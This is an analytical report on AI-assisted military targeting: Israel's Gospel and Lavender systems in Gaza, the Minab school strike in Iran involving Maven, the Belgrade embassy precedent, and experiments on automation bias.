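Intelligence analysts use Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to search for possible targets. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for a December 2024 investigation and reported that Gospel draws on hundreds of smaller prediction algorithms. Their inputs include intercepted messages, satellite images, social media and data from drones and underground sensors. Gospel produces coordinates for possible targets such as tunnels or buried rockets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging, and did a week's work in 30 minutes.

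Gospel also recommended the homes of suspected militants as targets, according to *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Such a recommendation is only as reliable as the judgement about the person who lives there, so the two systems are not fully separate.

Before the army had these tools, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it. With Gospel, an analyst vets the recommendation and a senior officer adds it to the army's target bank. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. One former officer told +972 Magazine that a person looked at every target before an attack but did not need to spend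 long on it. Another described working from a checklist and being judged by the number of targets.

The software's training data also lacked examples of places that had looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless. Analysts had thrown away the intelligence on sites they had examined and rejected, according to a review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank.

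### Lavender scored people

Six intelligence officers described the second system in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). By their account, Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then looked for similar traits among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

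Sources told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for appearing in Hamas files, or for often changing address or phone number. An officer told the Associated Press that family ties and intercepted calls were also considered. Some of these traits lose their value as evidence in a war. The United Nations estimated that 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes within two months of the war's start, so a change of address no longer suggested that someone was a militant. Nobody has reported whether the army adjusted the scores for this.

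People with scores above a threshold became potential targets, 37,000 of them at the peak. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then approved the list for general use. For junior militants, the only identity check it still required was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. An officer called B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checked dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

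B. may have slightly understated the value of his check. If Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of those 100 are women, checking that each target is male removes 50 errors and cuts the share of wrong targets from 10 to about 5 per cent. But B. also said that most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check could not catch those mistakes.

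### The army's reply

The army sent the press a statement about Lavender, which The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The table shows this statement and the army's answers to +972 Magazine beside the officers' claims.

| Disputed point | The officers' account | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources; the army has no AI that predicts whether someone is a terrorist |
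| 37,000 people | Marked as potential targets at the peak | Not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack |
| Errors | About 10 per cent, known in advance | No figure given |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is a man | Analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Staff assess the expected harm separately for each target |

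The army's and the officers' accounts are partly compatible, because the army described its directives and the officers described what they did. Soldiers can break a rule, or follow it only in form, while it remains in force.

The two sides do contradict each other about prediction, and the army's position on this point is weak. The officers who spoke to The Washington Post and the Associated Press also described a score for how likely a person was to be a militant. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the army's own data science and AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decision.

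There is less evidence for the hurried check. The 20-second figure comes from B. alone and covers only the identity check; someone still had to estimate the harm to civilians. Several officers described the rule that a target had to be male, and a person who spoke to The Washington Post said that this was the only corroboration required "at certain times". That person may be one of the six officers. The Guardian's report on Lavender used the same six officers' testimony, so it is not a second source.

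### Ten per cent of 37,000

If one in ten of the 37,000 entries was wrong, the list included 3,700 people who were not militants. That is only about one in 600 of the non-militants in Gaza. As in the launcher example, a low false alarm rate still produces many errors when real targets are rare.

The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. If the staff checked 400 people, the true figure could be from about 7 to 13 per cent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people, because of chance alone. It is also unclear what they counted as correct. +972 Magazine reported that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government and employed its police, so a policeman could have been counted as correct without belonging to the military wing. If the staff used the same phone data and files as the software, they would also have shared some of its errors.

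Israel's estimate that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza allows a rough test of the 90 per cent claim. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 names were right, the list held 33,300 real militants. Some of these would have belonged to Islamic Jihad, but Lavender would still have had to find nearly every member of both groups. Suppose the two groups had 35,000 members between them and Lavender found 80 per cent, which would be impressive. The list would then hold 28,000 militants and 9,000 other people, an error rate of 24 per cent. The membership figures are too rough to show that this happened, but they make an error rate of 10 per cent look optimistic for a list of that length.

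### Moving the threshold

B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lengthened the list by lowering the threshold for attack, because their superiors kept demanding more. At times they also broadened the definition of a Hamas operative, and the software then listed civil defence workers and police officers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data already included such people.

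Lowering the threshold can raise the error rate among the people attacked on a given day by more than it raises the rate for the whole list. Suppose the army starts with 37,000 names, 3,700 of them wrong, and lowers the threshold to add 5,000 more, half of them wrong. The error rate for the whole list rises from 10 to about 15 per cent. But if officers have already dealt with the higher scores and attack only the new names that day, half of that day's targets are wrong. They could not detect this increase from a sample taken weeks earlier at the old threshold.

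A reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name could not make up for that. The person who sets the threshold decides how many errors reach the reviewers, and these reviewers had no way to find most of them. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army treated mistakes "statistically", meaning it accepted not knowing whether the software was right about a particular person.

Some officers defended that approach. One argued that an army at war cannot spend an analyst's time on every junior militant. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He was right that grief can affect judgment, but emotion and pressure can also affect the mechanism's results, because officers lower its threshold when they run short of targets.

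### Corroboration from the same data

The Washington Post reported more variation in vetting than +972 Magazine did. Its sources said that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. One person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

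Lack of staff does not fully explain this. The army's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If each had spent eight hours a day on the Lavender list, they could have checked all 37,000 people for half an hour each in about eight days. They had other work, including the targets from Gospel, so the checks would have taken longer. But a check that takes weeks is possible in a war that lasts many months, if commanders are willing to wait.

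Some of the checks that did take place added little. Soldiers obtained live photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but they confirmed only a person's identity. If Lavender had wrongly marked someone as a militant, a match would only have helped the army find him. Some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that these people were still active members of militant groups.

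An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. Commanders therefore could not tell whether two reports that agreed were independent.

The army told The Washington Post that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, and an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

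### A launcher grip and a list of students

Errors can also enter earlier, during translation, because a scoring system may treat a mistranslated call as evidence. The Washington Post reported that internal auditors found some of the army's Arabic-language software failed to recognize important slang. Hamas members often said "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. The intelligence unit that built the systems had also cut its number of Arabic specialists.

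In February 2025, the Associated Press published an intelligence officer's account of two errors that people caught. In one, a program mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a grenade launcher's tube. It chose the second meaning, which could have put people who were discussing payments on target lists. The army requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review every translated call used to identify a target, but the person verifying this translation missed the mistake at first. The intelligence officer caught it because he happened to be there.

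The other error involved a spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list titled "finals" in Arabic, with the names of at least 1,000 students, but the system had identified them as potential militants. The spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in the files, and the officer recognised what it was.

In both cases, a person could catch the machine's error without better software. Someone who knew both meanings of the word could spot the first mistake by checking the Arabic, and the second was obvious to someone who opened the file and thought about its title. A reviewer who saw only a score, or who listened only for a man's voice, would have missed both. The Associated Press noted that hearing the original audio or reading the translated transcript took an extra step.

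Luck played a large part, however, because the required check on the translation had already failed when the officer noticed the problem. Nobody knows how many similar errors were missed because no such officer was in the room. The same man said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew, and he worried about officers under 20 who had to find targets quickly. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that some people are lazy and others are afraid of contradicting the machine and being wrong.

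### Rules that outweighed the reviewers

The officers' testimony suggests that the number of civilians killed depended more on the rules of engagement, which set out whom forces may attack and how much harm to civilians is allowed, than on the 20-second checks of Lavender's targets. Much of the criticism of Lavender concerns those checks.

An officer called A. gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If forces destroyed 100 such homes and killed everyone inside, and Lavender had wrongly identified ten of the 100 men as militants, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect identity check would stop ten strikes and save 110 of them. The other 900 would die in strikes on correctly identified militants. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would stop all 100 strikes if staff counted the people in each house correctly. B. said that attacks became "really difficult"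 when the army lowered its limit to five, and that the army later raised it again.

The count of remaining residents was also unreliable. The Washington Post reported that, for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one soldier's unit estimated the share of residents who remained by dividing the number of mobile phones connected to a nearby tower by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method did not count people whose phones were switched off or children who had none. If half of a district's 10,000 residents remained but only 2,500 phones were on, the light would be green. It would also be green for a full building in a mostly empty district. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

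In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) also doubts that careless approval is the main danger. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars often assume, without evidence, that reviewers rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. An experiment Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues found no automation bias. Shereshevsky worries more that software can produce so many lawful targets that armies attack far more of them than they once could. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and a shortage of targets used to limit attacks.

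Sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of valuable targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. It did not run out in 2023. Commanders decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank, but they could hardly have acted on that decision without a quick way to produce tens of thousands of names. Blaming only the policy or only the software would therefore be a mistake. Shereshevsky leaves open whether Israel would have caused much less destruction without these systems.

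The argument also does not excuse the reviewers for spending only 20 seconds on each target, because a proper check would have saved the 110 people in the example.

### What only the army knows

Al-Quds (2025) carried a report that Israeli and American officials had acknowledged that AI tools sometimes led to mistaken identities, arrests and civilian deaths. In 2026 Haaretz obtained internal army documents about a different system, which runs on drones, detects and classifies targets in flight, and determines what information to pass on. None of this reporting gives an error rate for Gospel or Lavender.

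It is unclear how many people the army attacked because of Lavender. The officers said Lavender received general approval about two weeks into the war. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save bombs, but another said the army began to pursue everyone on the list a few weeks into the war. If E. is right, the army may have attacked only a small part of the list under the 20-second check, but if the other officer is right, it could have attacked a large part.

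The army's records could settle most of this. A log of the reviews would show how long each one took, which files the reviewer opened and how many names the reviewer rejected. Daily records of the threshold would show how often officers lowered it. Finding the error rate would take more work, because someone would have to establish who the dead were from evidence Lavender had not used. The army has published none of these records, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

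In November 2023, an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon hit a car and killed three sisters, aged 10 to 14, and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had probably picked out a house, that other intelligence could have placed a person there, and that people in the target room would then have decided to strike the car. He said the mistake could have happened at any of those points. A military spokesperson denied that AI was used during the strike itself but refused to say whether it had helped select the target.

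## The Minab school strike of February 2026

People had recorded a building in the Iranian city of Minab as a military facility and did not correct the record after it became a school. Years later, software helped put it on the target list for the first day of a war. The false description came from people, whereas in Gaza software estimated who was a militant.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. About an hour later, at around 10:45 local time according to a provincial governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during lessons. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. A UN fact-finding mission found that the first missile struck the lower floor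 and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved, according to a report quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

The exact death toll is uncertain. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren, and an independent count found 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

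President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, without evidence. NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Planners had the correct coordinates for the building they meant to hit but a wrong description of what it was.

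Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose articles the Los Angeles Times carried. Many other outlets have repeated those articles, but repeating them does not confirm them further.

### A naval building becomes a school

The building used to belong to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the building from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had been operating since 2016, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Other images suggest that the dividing walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

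Information about the school was public. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that it had a website and social media accounts, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), the regional command that carried out the strike. He told Congress in May that the school was on an active Guard cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer placed the school inside the same walled compound as the base, and some pupils were the children of Guard officers who worked next door. But the UN mission found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes, and the missiles hit the school building itself.

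The mistake may have lasted so long partly because the compound was still a naval base. An analyst who confirmed this would have missed the error unless they also checked whether each building still belonged to the base.

### A remark in the wrong system

In 2019, one analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that the United States uses to develop targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

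That database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for it. MIDB holds basic intelligence on installations and forces around the world and serves as the national database for target lists and no-strike lists.

A single missed correction left the school recorded as a Guard facility and could also explain why it was evidently not on the no-strike list. Planners who compared the target with that list would have found no conflict, but the comparison was not an independent check.

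It is unclear whether the 2019 analyst, or anyone who later reviewed the building, formally requested a correction. Under the American procedure described earlier, only certain accounts can change validated entries, so a person who notices an error may not be able to fix it. The later reviewers' conduct is harder to explain than the first analyst's. They may not have seen the remarks, or may have taken earlier reviews as proof that the description was accurate.

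In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which will automate more of the work. Both systems are in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule. When the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, two months after the strike, it still treated MIDB as the authoritative source.

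MARS might have helped if it had linked the analyst's remarks to the target record. At least two systems that analysts use to record remarks on images have historically not been connected to the target database, so a better database alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Someone would also have had to decide that the remarks justified a new description.

The Pentagon knew that target records went out of date and had corrected them in bulk before. In the mid-2010s, some of its target data for Syria proved to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system. From 2017, they used new satellite images and other intelligence to update the records for several thousand targets in North Korea. Updating the critical information took more than a year. The Pentagon could not have done this for all of Iran in the last days of February 2026, but checking the sites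 chosen for the first day would have been a much smaller job.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated in seven years, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that these images did not show the school. But seven years before the strike was 2019, and the school's painted walls and pitch were visible in 2018. Either the images were older than reported or too poor to show such details, or people looked at them without asking what the building was for. New images would have fixed problems of age or quality, but people might still not have asked what the building was for.

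### Onto the list for the first day

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Airwars research cited by The Intercept (2026) found that far more sites were attacked in the first days of the war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's target list because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and Minab is close to the strait.

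Staff entered the Minab record into the Maven Smart System, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each one serves the operation's aims, used to take hours. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

A quick ranking of targets can be sensible and still place a false record high on the list, because it rates how useful an attack would be if the description is true. A Guard naval facility near the strait would rank high, so the error made the school look like a better target. A ranking would reveal the mistake only if it also took into account the description's age or whether other evidence contradicted it.

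Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that, according to the UN mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead traced the target to the uncorrected classification. Both accounts could be true, but then the outdated record would be only part of the explanation, and the new report of a commander's presence would have needed its own check.

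### The people who could still have stopped it

Several more people then handled the target. In US practice, these have traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

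The imagery specialists had the best chance of catching the error. The usual procedure requires someone to measure the exact point a weapon should hit, so a specialist probably looked closely at an image of the school's roof. But the specialist's task was to get the coordinates right. The lawyers had to judge whether it would be lawful to attack a target described as a Guard facility, and it could be. Anyone who estimated collateral damage would have started from the same description. The launch crews were far away, using a missile that flies to preset coordinates.

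The strike could have gone ahead even if none of these people was careless, because each could do a narrow job correctly and leave it to somebody else to determine what the building was.

Target vetting, the review meant to answer that question, looks at disagreements over what a target is and at any new images. It is optional under US doctrine, although a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom vetted targets before the operation, but it is unclear whether it vetted the school or what material the reviewers saw. Either the school was vetted poorly, or a commander skipped the one review designed to catch this kind of mistake.

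The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says CNN reported that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence on possible targets, for reasons of "expediency". CNN's sources said this led directly to the strike. If so, the decision to proceed was a deliberate risk as well as an oversight, but the account doesn't establish that any of the warnings mentioned Minab.

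Another opportunity to check the target came shortly before the attack. Albergotti says people usually review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice something odd, they request an analysis by computer vision software, which can compare old and new images and find small changes. Nobody has established whether anyone requested this for Minab. As described, the practice has a weakness because staff use the software best suited to finding a change only after somebody suspects one.

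The New Indian Express reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, after negotiations with Iran collapsed. A basic check of each target needn't take long. If someone spent five minutes per target comparing the coordinates with a public map and searching for schools and hospitals nearby, 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which ten people could finish in one long day. This check would not find every mistake, but it should find a school that has its own website.

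The government also chose the deadline itself. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from haste under attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. An air defence crew that sees a missile symbol on its screen cannot put off its decision for a day, but Centcom's planners could have postponed striking a building they had not checked, unless the delay would have endangered the rest of the operation.

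### A team of ten becomes a team of one

The military had staff whose job included this kind of search. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. The programme became official in 2022 and had about 200 people, around 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The teams helped compile no-strike lists, told commanders where civilians were concentrated and suggested smaller or more precise weapons, The Public's Radio reports. They also worked with commanders to make sure targets were military.

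Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the civilian protection programme, cutting its staff by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and the command refilled only a handful of posts during the Iran operations. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

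The civilian-harm team did not review the Minab site before the strike. Officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg gave two reasons, the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. The review was never compulsory, though it had become routine in recent years. With the five-minute search described above, a team of ten could have covered 1,000 targets in a day, while one person would have needed more than ten working days. A team of ten would still have needed to see the plan to find an error in it.

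Bloomberg's sources left open whether the team would have noticed the school. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who had been a senior adviser in the programme, told ProPublica that he couldn't help thinking of what might have been, though he was forced out of his job and so has a personal stake in the answer. There is good reason to think the team would have had a better chance than the other reviewers, because mapping the civilians around a target means looking for schools, homes and clinics in sources other than the target record. The other reviewers were asking whether to attack a Guard facility and had little reason to look for a school.

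However, the team would not have provided an independent check if it had consulted only the no-strike list in MIDB, because it would have repeated the database's mistake.

### How much of this was AI?

Politicians and journalists suspected almost immediately that AI had played a role in the strike. On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. Centcom declined to comment on AI's role because of the investigation.

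The first detailed explanation was human error. Albergotti reported on 18 March that, according to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, analysts had missed the changes or failed to put them in the database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented it. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker who doubts automatic recognition, had no inside knowledge of the strike but also thought that the missile had simply flown to the coordinates it was given.

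In September, the officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind possible targets. The officials did not know why the staff expected this.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such software often come to understand it differently from what the contract says.

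These accounts are mostly consistent. People created the false record, and no source claims that an algorithm mistook the school for a naval building. Software then helped move the record quickly through the system, and some staff assumed it was also checking for old data. If Palantir is right that Maven wasn't meant to find such problems, the staff's mistake was more serious, because they were relying on a check that didn't exist.

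This is an error of omission. An officer who sees no warning can't tell whether the software checked for problems and found none or never checked. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-reviews the intelligence and flags inconsistencies, which brings Maven closer to what those staff had expected.

It is much harder to say how far this expectation caused the strike. The officials did not say how many people shared it, or whether any of them handled the Minab record. Someone who trusted Maven less might have opened a recent picture of the school, or might still have trusted MIDB and not looked. If Maven logs what its users open, the inquiry could check whether anyone looked at a recent image before approving the target, but the logs would not show what they believed about the software.

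The role of language models is even less clear. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account establishes that Claude handled the Minab record. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, but Maven contains a lot of software besides language models.

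NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an "AI kill chain." This goes further than the officials, who listed overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence, compressed planning and the staff cuts. The March reports blamed only the humans, which leaves out that some of them thought a machine was checking their work.

### A finished investigation that nobody has published

The inquiry's report could settle several of these questions. Cooper ordered the inquiry in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The general's team submitted its findings to Centcom in April, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

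In October, senior Pentagon officials said privately that they intended to hold back the report on the strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing. As of early December, the report appears to be unpublished. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but this would have little effect if the Pentagon can keep calling the report incomplete. The Senate's draft also includes a provision intended to force the report's release.

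Analysts assessed the damage within a week of the strike, mainly to establish whether the missiles had hit and damaged the intended target. CNN reported that by early July commanders had not ordered the next standard stage, a review of all the available intelligence about the attack. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a similar assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

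CNN's sources said that Centcom had restricted access to interviews with people involved in the strike to a few officers, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used the information. Other records in MIDB may have the same fault as the one for Minab, and staff will find them harder to recognise if secrecy keeps them from learning exactly how that record survived so many reviews.

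### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

An earlier American mistake shows that much of this can happen without AI. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about 20. The intended target, a few hundred metres away, was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought and supplied arms.

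George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. A CIA officer had the target agency's street address but no map that showed the building. The officer estimated its position from the house numbers on nearby streets, a method far too rough for aiming bombs, and arrived at the location of the Chinese embassy. China had moved its embassy there in 1996, but the American databases of places to avoid still listed its old address. Later reviewers checked the same coordinates and databases and found nothing wrong.

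One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms agency and called colleagues about it, but the attack went ahead. China rejected the American explanation, and some newspapers later reported that the bombing was deliberate. If Tenet's account is correct, the two cases are very similar.

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main error | Correct description of the target, wrong building | Intended building, outdated description |
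| Failure of the no-strike check | The list had the embassy's old address | The school was evidently not on the list |
| Person who noticed something | An intelligence officer, before the attack | An analyst, in 2019 |
| What happened to the doubt | Telephone calls did not stop the attack | The remarks stayed in an unconnected tool |
| Pace | The CIA nominated only this target in the campaign | Forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day |
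| Software | Databases and digital maps, with no AI in the selection | Maven, using the existing target record |

Old records that every reviewer relies on are therefore enough to cause such a disaster, and so is a doubt that never reaches anyone who can act on it. The CIA had only one target to get right in 1999, and its reviewers still missed the mistake, so more time might not have saved the school.

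Automation probably added speed at Minab. Palantir's chief technology officer estimated that each planned target for the 2003 Iraq war took one person about six to 13 days of work. Maven does part of that work in minutes. Political leaders ordered the huge opening assault, but software made it easier to carry out with little time to prepare.

The reviewers in 1999 wrongly trusted the CIA's work and the databases, and in 2026 some staff apparently also trusted software to do a check that nobody had assigned to it. An officer can telephone a colleague and ask whether they looked at a recent picture. It is harder to find out whether a system with more than 150 inputs used one, particularly if the officer doesn't know which inputs show the building as it is now.

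The comparison can't measure either effect, because the wars, targets and organisations were different. But even if software makes no record less accurate, faster targeting can lead to more mistaken strikes by letting commanders attack more sites. Suppose one target record in 500 describes a place that has since become a school or a clinic. A commander who attacks 50 sites from the database has about a 10 per cent chance of hitting at least one such place, while one who attacks 1,000 would hit two on average.

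## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

The Minab inquiry found that some staff had trusted Maven to flag old intelligence, but one incident can't show how often people make that mistake. Experiments give a better estimate, because the researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong and can count how often people accept them. Their results conflict, partly because the researchers chose to count different things. In some studies people deferred to a machine that answered at random, in another they ignored it, and in a third they approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine.

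### Ten aircraft and a random adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy, going by the shape of its wings and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look.

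People first gave their own answer, then received advice from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. In about one round in nine, no advice came and the first answer stood.

Regardless of these descriptions, Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice would be right, so every adviser was right about half the time. With only two possible answers, this was no better than tossing a coin, and anyone who knew that would have ignored the advice. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

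People who knew a little about AI changed their answers most. The predicted rate of changing an answer after advice from the AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners lean towards algorithm aversion, those with a little knowledge towards automation bias, and those with a lot of knowledge towards neither.

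The figures don't quite support that, because they count every change of answer, whether the machine led someone to correct a mistake or to abandon a right answer. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 right answers out of five (53 per cent) in practice. A person who is guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

An analysis in the appendix is more useful because it separates good changes from bad ones. Among people with low practice scores, about half of the changes that followed the AI's advice were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people decide when to follow its advice, though this analysis covers only part of the sample.

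### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they separated the cases where the AI's advice was right from those where it was wrong. They used only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

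| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |

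The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The AI was wrong in about half of the rounds. Counting only those rounds gives rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, which better measure how people respond to a machine's error.

Even those rates don't measure the share of wrong reports that would get past a person, because a round counts as automation bias only if someone started with the right answer and gave it up. People who had already made the same mistake as the AI are not counted, though their final answers were just as wrong.

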